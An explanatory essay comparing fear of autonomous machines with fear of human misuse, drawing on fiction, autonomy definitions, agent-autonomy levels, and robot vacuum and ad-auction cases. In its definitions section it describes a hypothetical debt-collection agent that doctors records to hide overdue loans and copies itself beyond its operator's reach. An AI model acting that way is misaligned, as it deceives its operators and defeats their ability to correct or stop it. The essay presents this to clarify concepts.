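# Fear of machines that think for themselves, and whether it differs from fear of misuse by people

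## The fear and the question it raises

Many people are uneasy about machines that act on their own, and novelists and playwrights have written about that unease for two centuries. Yet almost no one is alarmed by a robot vacuum steering itself around a living room. Many people do become wary when a machine is described as one that "thinks for itself", often before they have heard what it does. Unattended operation, in which a machine carries out a task without a person directing each step, can't fully explain this wariness, because the vacuum does that too.

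The fear might be a response to signs of a mind in the machine, to the prospect of losing control over it, or to the people behind it, whether its owners or rivals who will use it to get ahead. Or the hazard might be real, and the fear a reasonable response to it. A further question is whether this fear differs from the fear that people will misuse machines. The answer matters in practice because someone who is afraid of bad owners will want laws, courts and police, while someone who is afraid of the machine will want engineers to build it differently or not at all. The two fears are easy to confuse in ordinary speech, since a person who says "I don't trust that thing" may mean the machine, the company that sold it, or the neighbour who bought it.

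### What the word "fear" covers

People use "fear" for at least three states that need not occur together. The first is eeriness, the unnerved feeling that some machines cause, which a person can also have in front of a waxwork they know to be harmless. The second is the emotion of fear, with a racing heart and an urge to get away. The third is a considered judgement of risk, a belief, reached by weighing reasons, that harm is likely or would be grave. An actuary can hold such a belief about house fires without feeling afraid.

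Čapek (1923) gives these states to different characters in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the play that gave English the word "robot". It is set in an island factory that makes artificial workers out of synthetic living matter, and it ends with the workers wiping out humanity. When the manager shows two labouring robots to a visitor, Helena Glory, she remarks that they make her "feel so strange". She has come to liberate the robots and doesn't expect them to hurt her. Her servant Nana is frightened. She says that spiders scare her less and that the dog howls when robots are about. Dr. Gall, the factory's head of experiments, instead has reasons for concern: people have stopped having children, manufacturers and governments keep ordering more robots, and it looks to him "like the end".

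Gall also notices that alarm and a judgement of risk can occur separately. With robots surrounding the house, he regrets that the factory gave them all the same face. Asked whether different faces would have helped, he can only answer that it would not have been "such an awful sight". The robots would have been just as numerous and strong. Harry Domin, the manager, by contrast, acts on a judgement of risk and shows hardly any alarm. He orders a gunboat six months before the revolt because "there were signs", jokes to his wife that bolts and screws would rebel sooner than his robots, and goes on planning new factories.

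The distinction matters for evidence as well as for drama. Recording whether people shudder in an experiment is different from surveying how likely they think a catastrophe is, and a result about one doesn't apply to the other without further argument.

### How an intuition can be right for the wrong reason

An intuition tracks a feature when it rises and falls with that feature. Researchers can test what an intuition tracks by changing one feature and keeping the rest the same. If people's unease about a machine grew when its makers gave it a face, but not when they gave it a weapon, the unease would be tracking the face.

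A fear can track a real danger even when people describe that danger wrongly. For centuries Europeans blamed malaria on bad air from marshes, which is what the Italian name means. The air was harmless, but mosquitoes breed in marshes, so fear of marsh air rose and fell roughly with a real danger, and people who moved uphill were safer. Because they were wrong about the cause, they were also wrong about many of the remedies. Unease about thinking machines could be similar. People might wrongly believe that a machine hates them and still be uneasy about the right machines. They might also have a sensible theory of the danger and fear the wrong ones.

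Both kinds of error appear in Shelley (1818), *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus*. Victor Frankenstein, a student, makes a living creature and abandons it. Two years later, he sees the creature in a flash of lightning near the spot where his young brother was strangled, and is immediately certain that the creature is the murderer. He is right, and he concludes that the creature is depraved and delights in carnage. The creature says that he began benevolent and that the way people treated him turned him to murder. If that is true, Victor identified the killer correctly but misunderstood why he killed.

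The villagers judge the creature even less fairly. When he steps into a cottage, newly alive and hungry, the children shriek, a woman faints, and a crowd drives him out with stones. He has hurt no one by then, though he has eaten a shepherd's breakfast. People are as horrified by him before he becomes dangerous as after, so they are reacting to his looks. Victor perhaps deserves a little more credit, because he also has the place and the hour as evidence, and knows how strong the creature is. But if the sight alone convinced him, he would have condemned an innocent creature just as quickly. A novel can only illustrate this point, and it takes experiments to find out what real people's unease depends on.

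### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

An AI agent is an AI system that is given a task and takes a series of actions to finish it, such as running programs or sending messages. Suppose a lender puts one in charge of collecting overdue loans. This example will illustrate the other terms needed for the dispute about machines and their users.

Misuse is harm that a person does by deliberately using a working machine for a harmful end. A clerk at the lender misuses the agent if he tells it to send the repayments to his own account. Intended use means using a machine for the purpose its owner built or bought it for, whether or not that harms others. If the agent hounds borrowers day and night because the lender wanted it to, nobody has misused it.

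Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want from it. Suppose the lender wants fewer overdue loans, but the agent pursues fewer loans *marked* overdue. It edits the records because that is quicker than collecting the money. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a machine whose behaviour they object to. The agent might have copied itself to computers that the lender can't reach. Or the lender might have dismissed everyone who knew how to collect loans without the agent, so it can't switch the agent off and still collect its loans.

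These conditions can occur separately or together. A misaligned agent is still under control if the lender quickly spots the doctored records and shuts it down. Loss of control can occur without a villain or a hostile machine, as the case of the dismissed staff shows. If a thief releases an agent that nobody, including the thief, can stop, misuse leads to loss of control.

### Four writers on who is to blame

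Long before anyone could build thinking machines, writers disagreed about what would make them dangerous. They usually blamed the machine's will, the maker's conduct or the owner's greed.

Shelley mostly blames the maker. Meeting Victor on a glacier, the creature tells him that "misery made me a fiend" and offers to be virtuous again if Victor will make him happy. Victor, who had been ready to kill him, feels for the first time that a creator has duties towards his creature. He promises to make him a companion, but then tears the half-finished body apart. The creature's answer, "You are my creator, but I am your master", shows that Victor has lost control of him. The creature has a will of his own and at the end loathes himself for what he did, but he also asks why he alone should count as the criminal. Greed plays little part, since nobody owns him or profits from him. Shelley seems to have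 shifted the blame later. According to the editors of the University of Virginia's online text, Victor's own hubris is at fault in the 1818 edition, but in her 1831 revision he is at the mercy of fate or chance.

In June 1863, *The Press* of Christchurch published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand. The letter applies the new theory of evolution to machines, and involves neither a murderous creature nor a negligent maker. Butler argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, which does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Each improvement gives them more "self-acting power", which he expected to do for them what intellect had done for humans. He thought they would have no jealousy, avarice or evil passions. They would look after people about as well as people look after horses and dogs,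 because they would need human hands to feed them, repair them and build new machines.

On Butler's account, human interest drives the process. Every improvement is worth having, more people spend their lives tending machinery each year, and supremacy passes to the machines without a fight. Butler ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. If that is impossible, he adds, people have already raised a race of beings "whom it is beyond our power to destroy". The letter is partly a joke (he imagines courtship between steam engines), but its argument is serious and doesn't depend on malice. As Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise of machines over man*, Butler used it again in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as "Book of the Machines".

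In the third act of Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), with the robots at the garden railing, the architect Alquist asks who is to blame. Hallemeier, who runs the robots' training, blames only the robots. Alquist blames everyone in the room for pursuing profit and progress. Gall then confesses that he secretly altered a few hundred robots to make them more irritable and more like people. Helena, Domin's wife, says he did it because she begged him to, hoping that more human robots would hate people less. Busman, the business manager, says the alteration can't matter because there is only one altered robot to every million ordinary ones. He blames the sheer number of robots, which he says depends on demand, whatever the management would like.

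Busman's arithmetic is weaker than it sounds, because the leader outside is Radius, one of the robots that Gall altered, and a revolt doesn't need many leaders. Radius has already told Helena, "I want to be master over people", which is a clear case of a machine with a will of its own. But Busman has a point about demand. Čapek has Gall report that universities had petitioned for limits on production, but the shareholders refused and governments wanted more robots for their armies. Before Helena learns of the revolt, she reads in a week-old newspaper that robot soldiers in a war have killed more than seven hundred thousand citizens, evidently on their commander's orders, so the robots were being used as intended. The robots who later kill everyone on their own account had first killed for their owners, and when Alquist asks why they did it, Radius tells him to read history.

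Later readers have often taken *R.U.R.* as a story of slave revolt. Čapek complained that critics paid the robots too much attention. After George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton joined a public discussion of the play in London, he replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots" (quoted on Seton Hill University's page on the play).

According to Encyclopedia.com's entry on *I, Robot*, the murderous robot was a stock figure by the 1930s, and the young Isaac Asimov was bored with it. His robots have rules built into their brains. The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Obedience comes second and self-preservation third. But in *I, Robot*, Asimov (1950) did not entirely dismiss the fear. In the story "Little Lost Robot", the mathematician Peter Bogert accuses the robot psychologist Susan Calvin of a "Frankenstein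 Complex", but admits that it has "a certain justification" and that this is why the First Law exists.

Calvin has good reason to worry. Technicians at a research base work in radiation for periods too short to hurt them, but the robots keep rushing in to drag them out, wrecking themselves when the radiation is strong. The government therefore gets the manufacturer to build a few robots with only the first half of the First Law, offering a fortune and threatening anti-robot legislation if the company refuses. Calvin explains why the missing half matters. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight over a man without breaking the law it has left, because it would know it could catch the weight in time. It could then decide not to catch the weight and let the man die.

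So far the fault lies with the owners and with a company that gave in to them. Then an exhausted physicist swears at one of the modified robots and tells it to "go lose yourself". It hides among sixty-two identical machines and lies about which one it is. Bogert thinks the robot is following the order to the letter, and rather admires its ingenuity. Calvin thinks it resents its inferior masters, and that this resentment grows each time it outwits them. For much of the story the robot's behaviour fits both explanations, so neither expert can tell which is right by watching it.

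That quarrel is no longer only found in fiction. In late 2026, people give AI agents whole jobs, and the agents, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research used to build their successors.

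## What it means for a machine to think for itself

Saying that an AI agent "thinks for itself" can mean any of six things. Some have been true of machines since the steam engine, and at least one may not be true of any machine yet. People often confuse them, so this section explains each one separately, using an example of a machine that has that property but lacks the next.

### Six senses of the phrase

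In the least demanding sense, a machine thinks for itself if it operates unattended. A thermostat does this when it switches the heating on and off all winter. It isn't mysterious, because a person wrote its rule and anyone who reads the rule can predict what the thermostat will do.

When a machine's behaviour comes from data, its makers can't foresee in detail what it will do. They choose the examples and the training method, but training sets a huge number of internal values that none of them wrote. Wheeler's *Autonomy*, a chapter in a handbook on the ethics of AI, describes a network that had learned to sort pictures into cars and everything else. When researchers altered pictures of cars too slightly for people to notice, the network stopped classing them as cars. But a classifier of this kind only labels what it receives and doesn't make plans.

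A machine can choose its own steps towards a goal that a person has set. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, compare two robots. One receives a list of moves (forward a metre, turn left, forward a metre), while the other receives only a destination chosen by someone else and works out a route.

A machine has a goal of its own when its behaviour is guided by an aim that no designer or user meant it to have. The agent that doctored the lender's records has such a goal, but it may still stop as soon as the lender tells it to.

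A machine can disregard a command if it can receive an instruction and carry on regardless. Engineers sometimes build this ability in. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, discusses a car driving itself in a fast, closely spaced convoy. If the person inside asks to take the wheel, nobody supposes that the car feels anything about the request, but it may delay handing over control until it has left the convoy, because people may not be able to drive safely that close together.

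Sentience, finally, is the capacity to sense and feel, including pleasure and pain. Dogs have it, and no machine uncontroversially does.

These properties don't build on one another in a fixed order. The convoy car can put off a command without having a goal of its own, and a dog is sentient although no one trained it on data.

### Five machines compared

| Machine | Unattended operation | Learned behaviour its makers can't predict in detail | Chooses its own steps | Goal of its own | Can disregard a command | Sentience |
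|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Some do | Yes | No | No | No |
| Self-spreading worm | Yes | No | Barely | No | Disputed | No |
| Self-driving car | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Briefly, by design | No |
| Current AI agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Older chess programs search through possible moves using rules that programmers wrote, and newer ones learn by playing against themselves. Both kinds surprise their makers, who would play as well as the program if they could foresee its every move. Yet nobody has reason to fear these programs, because they do what they were built to do, which is try to win, and they can affect only the position on the board.

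The worm's row is close to the thermostat's, but worms have got badly out of control. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, described experiments at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto with programs that copied themselves onto idle computers to share out useful work, such as animation. Each worm consisted of segments on different machines, and when it needed another segment, a mechanism found a free machine and copied the program there. The paper opens with a passage from a John Brunner novel in which a worm's inventor boasts that "it can't be killed". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Viruses Can Be Healthy for Innovation*, Shoch and two colleagues left a small worm running one night and went home. The program became corrupted and crashed its host. The worm replaced the missing segment on another computer, which also crashed, and this continued through the building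 until scores of machines were down.

A larger case followed in 1988, when Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 connected computers within hours. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory recounts that it copied itself faster than Morris had anticipated, and that he and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing it. According to *The Morris Worm*, the FBI's history of the case, a friend of his told a reporter that Morris had meant it as a harmless experiment and that a programming error caused the spread. People lost control of the worm even though it had nothing that deserves to be called thought. It had no aim beyond the copying that Morris had programmed, and it had learned nothing. Whether it disregarded commands depends partly on how the phrase is defined, because the owners of the infected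 computers wanted it gone, but Morris hadn't built it to take orders from them.

The dispute over the self-driving car is about whose command counts. According to J3016, a ride-hailing fleet may automate even the choice of destination, but in line with purposes that a human dispatcher sets. When the convoy car keeps control of the steering, it follows its designers' earlier instruction over the passenger's later one. An AI agent that declines to help with a burglary is also following its developers' instruction if they trained it to decline. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) includes this kind of discretion in a scale for artificial teammates that runs from hard-coded tasks to full autonomy. At one level, the machine decides when to return control to a human. It would be more worrying if a machine disregarded an instruction that its developers meant it to obey.

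The other disputed entries for AI agents are harder to settle. When an agent does something nobody asked for, observers may disagree about whether it was pursuing an unintended aim or made a mistake, much as Asimov's two experts disagreed about the hidden robot. There is no agreed test for sentience. An agent trained on human writing can write fluently about pain whether or not it feels any, so what it says about itself is weak evidence of sentience.

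### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

An early argument that machines cannot think is that they only do as they are told. Ada Lovelace made it in her 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to "originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform."

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) discussed Lovelace's objection by citing the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had quoted it and added that it didn't rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself". By this Hartree meant something like a conditioned reflex on which learning could build. Turing agreed with him. He thought Lovelace had no evidence that the machine she described could do this, but that this didn't show it couldn't.

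Turing then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take people by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, because he worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He thought philosophers and mathematicians overlook this because they assume that a mind presented with a fact instantly sees everything that follows from it. Elsewhere in the paper, he described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to a number they hadn't tried.

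Turing expected his critics to say that when a machine surprised him, the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. They would have had a point. His Manchester program baffled onlookers because they had not worked out the rules he had written for it.

Turing gives a stronger reply later, when he proposes building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. He notes that these definitions don't assume the machine feels anything. He also predicts that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

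That ignorance is now normal with systems trained on data. Lovelace's claim depends on the words "know how". Nobody knows how to write rules that reliably pick out cars in photographs, but networks trained on labelled photographs can do it, so the claim as she worded it is false of them. A weaker version is still true, which is that people choose the data, the training method and the score that training is meant to raise, and the machine does what that process made it do. This is only limited reassurance, because what raises the score may not be what people wanted.

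Training also changes Turing's reply. In his examples, the machine's surprises seem to result from his careless arithmetic, which he could avoid by taking more care. But the makers of a trained network can inspect every number in it and still not know how it will treat an unfamiliar input until they run it, so their surprise doesn't come from carelessness. Still, it doesn't show that the machine has an aim nobody gave it. A chess program that taught itself to play can astonish its makers with its moves while pursuing the goal they gave it, checkmate.

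### Self-government and independence from an operator

Engineers and philosophers mostly use the word "autonomy", from the Greek for "self" and "law", to discuss what it means for a machine to think for itself. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) explains that for Immanuel Kant, autonomy is the will's capacity to give itself laws, which must also be universal. A being with this kind of autonomy can be held responsible for its actions. Engineers usually mean by autonomy only that a machine runs without an operator.

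Even specialists use the word "autonomy" loosely. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 papers on human-robot interaction that mentioned it. In 238 papers it was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those meant the absence of a human operator. Only three referred to a robot's pursuit of a goal that it represents internally, and only one to the ability to disregard human commands, although that ability is close to what frightened people in the stories. People outside the laboratory use the word even more loosely. Bächle (2023) observes in *The age of machine autonomy* that people commonly apply it to systems that operate in unforeseeable ways, and often to anything connected with AI.

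This looseness makes it easy to build a bad argument:

1. This robot is autonomous.
2. An autonomous being decides for itself what to pursue.
3. So this robot decides for itself what to pursue, and might decide to turn on people.

The first premise is true if "autonomous" means working without an operator, and the second is plausible if the word means self-governing. The conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning in both premises, and no single meaning makes both true for an ordinary warehouse robot. The robot might still be dangerous, but showing that would require a different argument.

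*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker and Kim, 2019) attributes much of the fear of autonomous machines to a mistaken idea of autonomy. Researchers contribute to the confusion as well as laypeople. Hooker and Kim quote a widely cited definition from AI research on which an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", and point to another group of researchers who measure autonomy by independence from the operator. SAE International avoids the word for driving systems, partly because even the most advanced of them obey their users' commands and aren't self-governing. *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents* argues that loose use of the word has left robotics without the concept of self-law-making, which it needs to distinguish a kind of robot that nobody has yet built.

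The same confusion can also produce false reassurance. The University of Cape Town essay argues that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will. It claims that machines lack all three because programming and outside inputs determine what they do, so people should call them "independent" instead of autonomous. It also warns that calling a weapon autonomous tempts people to avoid responsibility for what it does. That warning is sensible, but the argument relies heavily on determinism, and Hooker and Kim point out that human reasoning may be just as determined. Even if the argument is sound, a machine without free will can still get out of control, as Morris's worm did.

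Hooker and Kim draw a more hopeful conclusion from Kant. On their view, an agent acts autonomously only when coherent reasons can explain its behaviour, and its reasons are coherent only if they would still make sense if everyone who had them acted the same way. Lying for convenience fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies. A truly autonomous machine would therefore have to be ethical. Many philosophers doubt that wrongdoing is always incoherent. Even if it is, the argument only shows that unethical machines don't count as autonomous, and they could still do harm. Hooker and Kim imagine a caregiver robot that microwaves its owner's cat for dinner, which by their standard isn't autonomous. They accept that merely independent machines are a threat, so they are proposing what engineers should build if they try to make machines that think for themselves.

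Wheeler thinks the two ideas may differ only in degree. Drawing on the philosopher Margaret Boden, he suggests that a machine is more autonomous the more its own experience has shaped it, the more its behaviour arises from its own internal organisation, and the more it can examine and revise its own workings. He adds that the superintelligence of the nightmare scenarios would also need to form a plan of life and change it in light of evidence. If he is right, machines could become self-governing gradually, and those that learn have already begun to do so.

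### Grading the autonomy of AI agents

Engineers have graded automation for decades, beginning with a ten-level scale for undersea vehicles under remote control. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a version for AI agents with five levels, which they name after the user's role. They imagine a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI:

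- As an *operator*, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises articles on request.
- As a *collaborator*, the user divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- As a *consultant*, the user gives feedback while the agent plans and does the research.
- As an *approver*, the user gives permission at specified risky points.
- As an *observer*, the user only monitors.

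Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability, because the same agent with the same tools could run at any of these levels. An agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy on their scale if it does sums in the background all day without supervision, but it still can't do much harm.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 agents that the public could use by the end of 2025. Chat assistants were mostly in the lower three levels, and agents that operate a web browser were mostly in the top two. Some business agents start work when an email arrives and finish without human involvement. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others ran unattended, and the researchers could find no documented way to pause or stop those. A footnote defines "autonomy" as automation without a human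 in the loop, not independent volition.

That footnote helps resolve an apparent contradiction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, whereas Staufer and colleagues place several products at a level they describe as full autonomy. Both can be right if "fully autonomous" in the first paper means needing people in some way even less than an agent whose user only watches.

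The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. This is reasonable, because an unwatched agent can do more damage before anyone notices. But the levels don't measure misalignment, since an assistant at the lowest level could have a goal of its own and one at the highest could be doing exactly what its user wants. Users who approve fewer steps may also still be paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of its own coding agent. The longest unattended runs passed forty minutes, and experienced users checked fewer individual steps, but they interrupted more often when something looked wrong.

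### Which senses bear on safety

Every sense of "thinking for itself" except sentience can directly affect safety. Unattended operation removes the person who might have caught a mistake, and learned behaviour makes the mistake harder to foresee. Those two were enough to contribute to a death in Tempe, Arizona, even though the car involved had no goal of its own and disobeyed no one. The car, an Uber test vehicle with a safety driver on board, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. As Wheeler recounts, the software had classed her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact it registered the need for emergency braking, but Uber had left the car without automatic emergency braking for fear that false alarms would make it drive erratically.

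A machine that chooses its own steps may reach a good end by means its user would have forbidden, as in the example of the robot and the cat. If the machine has a goal of its own, forbidding particular means may not be enough, because the goal itself is wrong. The ability to disregard commands matters most when something else has already failed, because the obvious remedy is then to tell the machine to stop. Computer worms show that people can lose the ability to stop a program even when it isn't disobeying anyone.

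Whether a machine is sentient determines whether it can itself be harmed, and so whether people owe it anything. If a machine resisted being switched off, the danger would come from its aim of staying on and its ability to resist. A machine that could suffer might have both, but so could a machine that felt nothing. People's belief that a machine suffers could affect safety if it made them hesitate to switch the machine off, even if the belief were false.

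Kantian self-government matters mostly for whether a machine can be blamed, unless Hooker and Kim are right that it would also make the machine ethical. Wheeler doesn't think the self-driving car in Tempe had enough of it to be blameworthy. He leaves open whether the company, its engineers or the safety driver is to blame.

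## Robot vacuums and targeted advertising as test cases

A robot vacuum runs unattended and chooses its own steps, yet its owners tend to be fond of it. The software that picks advertisements on social media also runs unattended, and it learns from data in ways its makers can't foresee in detail. People complain about it, but few would say it thinks for itself. Both have been in use long enough to have a record of harm, so we can check how much of that harm came from their autonomy and how much from people.

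### How a robot vacuum works

Early Roombas, made by the American company iRobot, had no map of the home. They followed walls, bumped into obstacles and set off again in a random direction, as the science magazine Cosmos explains. Later models gained infrared sensors, which detect obstacles and dust better, and then cameras, which let them build a detailed map.

Mapping is difficult because the robot must work out its position at the same time, and each task depends on the other. It estimates how far it has travelled from its wheel rotations, compares what its sensors detect with what the map shows at that spot, and corrects both the map and its estimated position. A planning program then typically plans a path over the open floor in parallel strips, with a detour if someone has moved a chair. When the battery runs low, the robot plans a route back to its dock, which usually gives off an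 infrared signal to guide it in.

The owner can be at work while all this happens, so the vacuum scores high on unattended operation. Little about it makes that alarming, because it is too weak to do an adult much harm, it can't leave its floor, and its only goal is the one its owner bought it for. When it fails, it misses a corner or sucks up a shoelace, and anyone can pick it up. People who doubt that machines could turn against humans often cite it for these reasons. A camera and an internet connection extend its reach, though, and the worst incidents have depended on them.

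### How owners treat their vacuums

Owners might be calm because the vacuum is weak or because they see it as an appliance with no mind, but interviews with owners count against the second explanation.

Sung, Guo and colleagues (2007), in *My Roomba Is Rambo*, interviewed 30 Roomba owners in the United States and Europe. Twenty-one had named their vacuums, and 18 felt the machine had intentions, feelings and unique characteristics. When the researchers asked who lived in their household, three people listed the Roomba, with its name and age. One man knew his robots ran much the same software, but still described one as crazy and another as refined. Twenty-seven of the 30 had altered their homes to suit the robot, and one had bought a new refrigerator so the robot could clean under it.

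Most of these owners saw personality in the randomness of the robot's movements. When it kept missing the same spot or getting stuck under the same chair, it seemed to them to be behaving more like a person than a machine. In a machine this weak, unpredictability made people feel sorry for the robot and rescue it, even though unpredictability is supposed to be one of the frightening things about machines that think for themselves.

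Sung and colleagues recruited from an online forum for Roomba enthusiasts, so their figures can't show how common such feelings are. The trade magazine ERT reports a survey by Shark, a robot vacuum maker, which found that more than half of British owners name theirs and 63% think the machines have personalities. Shark has an interest in that result. The researcher Jodi Forlizzi compared families who had a Roomba with families who had a light stick vacuum. Only the Roomba changed anyone's routine, and Live Science reports that she attributed this to its autonomy, since the two cleaned about equally well. One woman told Forlizzi she had named her Roomba Manuel partly because it was "doing the work of a person". The US National Science Foundation cautions that the sample was too small to generalise from.

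Although these owners were enthusiasts, they show that people can see intentions in a machine that moves by itself without being afraid of it. Seeing a mind in a machine is therefore not enough to cause fear, though it might add to fear when the machine is stronger or has a different shape. One owner wanted a robot dog, but his wife wouldn't have a "fake dog" in the house and was happier with robots that didn't look alive.

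### What has gone wrong with robot vacuums

In 2020 iRobot was testing development versions of its Roomba J7 in the homes of employees and paid volunteers. The machines photographed what was in front of them, and iRobot sent the pictures to Scale AI, a company that hires workers worldwide to label AI training data. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that workers in Venezuela posted at least 15 of the images in social media groups where they discussed their work. One showed a woman on the toilet, and others a child. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) reports that the groups were on Facebook and Discord.

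iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI and pointed out that the testers had signed consent agreements. The agreements that testers later passed to journalists did mention machine learning, but they never said that other people would look at the pictures. Several testers had assumed that software did most of that work, or that only iRobot's own staff would see anything.

The vacuum's autonomy played a small part in this. Few people would carry a running camera into an occupied bathroom, but a robot that finds its own way may go in if the door is open. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group that campaigns against surveillance, argued that residents can't control who will be in front of a camera that moves around the house. But the robot collected pictures because iRobot had built it to, and only people handled the pictures afterwards.

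Autonomy mattered even less when strangers took over several Deebot X2 vacuums, made by the Chinese company Ecovacs, in American homes in May 2024. According to Cyber Daily's *Robot vacuum cleaners yell racial slurs, chase pets after cyber attack* (2024), the intruder used the live camera feed and the remote control. One owner, who suspected a teenager was responsible, restarted his vacuum and changed the password, but the trouble continued, and he moved the machine to the garage. On the same day, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*, another Deebot chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while someone shouted abuse through its speaker.

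A person was steering the vacuum that chased a dog and swore, so it had less autonomy than on an ordinary day, even though it must have seemed to have a will of its own. This was misuse, made easier by poor security. Ecovacs, the manufacturer, blamed credential stuffing, in which intruders try passwords stolen from other websites, according to the OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). But security researchers had already warned the company of significant flaws, according to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024). In October 2024, a team from the Australian broadcaster ABC showed how exposed the machines were by photographing a consenting owner through his own Deebot without entering the building, as Fell (2024) describes in *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio*.

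In the most recent case, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. According to Lichtenberg (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that he could access live video, microphones, maps of people's homes and data on the machines' status. He did not exploit this access and reported the problem to journalists, who alerted DJI. The company says it has fixed the flaw, although TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported at the time that the fix was incomplete.

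This episode happened because DJI's servers failed to check who owned which Romo. Nobody misused the vacuums, which were working normally, and the same mistake would have exposed a baby monitor. Yet *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes the episode as an AI system malfunction, because the vacuums navigate autonomously. A count of such incidents is therefore poor evidence of how often autonomy itself causes harm.

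Ecovacs collects photos, videos and voice recordings from inside customers' homes to train its AI, according to ABC reporting quoted in the blog post *Insecure Deebot robot vacuums collect photos and audio to train AI*. The company says its users are willing participants in a product improvement programme. Owners might object to this collection even though it involves no intruder or mistake. In this dispute, it counts as intended use, so their complaint would be against Ecovacs rather than the vacuum.

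### How an advertising system picks an ad

When someone opens Facebook, the platform has a space to fill and many advertisers who would like to fill it. It holds an instant auction among them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to rank the ads:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

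The bid is the amount the advertiser offers for a result, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the software's estimate of how likely this user is to produce that result. The quality score rates the ad's text and image. The ad with the highest total value wins. Multiplying the bid by the estimated action rate makes commercial sense because a high bid for a click earns the platform nothing if the user never clicks.

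Suppose an employer advertises a job and bids $1 per click for everyone. The software predicts that people in group A will click 2% of the time and people in group B 1% of the time. A rival ad is worth $15 per thousand views in both groups. If the two ads have the same quality score, that score doesn't affect the outcome.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's bid per click | $1 | $1 |
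| Predicted clicks per thousand views | 20 | 10 |
| Value of a thousand views of the job ad | $20 | $10 |
| Value of a thousand views of the rival ad | $15 | $15 |
| Winner | Job ad | Rival ad |

Only group A sees the job ad, though nobody chose that. The employer bid the same amount for everyone, and group membership isn't part of the formula. Group B would have clicked half as often as group A, but the auction turned that moderate difference into total exclusion. To reach group B, the employer would have to bid more than $1.50 per click. Real auctions rank ads for each person, and the competing ads keep changing, so the split is usually partial.

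The audience can be unbalanced even if the predictions are equal. Suppose men and women are both predicted to click 1.5% of the time, so that a thousand views of the job ad are worth $15 in either group. If other advertisers will pay more to reach women, the best rival ad might be worth $18 for women and $12 for men, and then only men see the job ad. This is a small example of structural harm, which arises from competition or incentives among many parties, none of whom intends it. The employer may not have chosen the bid, since advertisers on Meta's platforms generally set a budget and the software bids for them.

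### Ali and colleagues' experiments on Facebook

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether Facebook's auctions had such effects. Until then, most concern had been about advertisers who deliberately excluded people. In 2016, for example, ProPublica journalists bought housing ads that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". To separate the auctions' effects from advertisers' choices, Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. They compared ads that ran at the same time and targeted the same kind of audience, changing one thing at a time.

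Identical ads reached an audience that was over 55% male when the daily budget was very low and under 45% male when it was high. This fits the idea that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions to show them ads.

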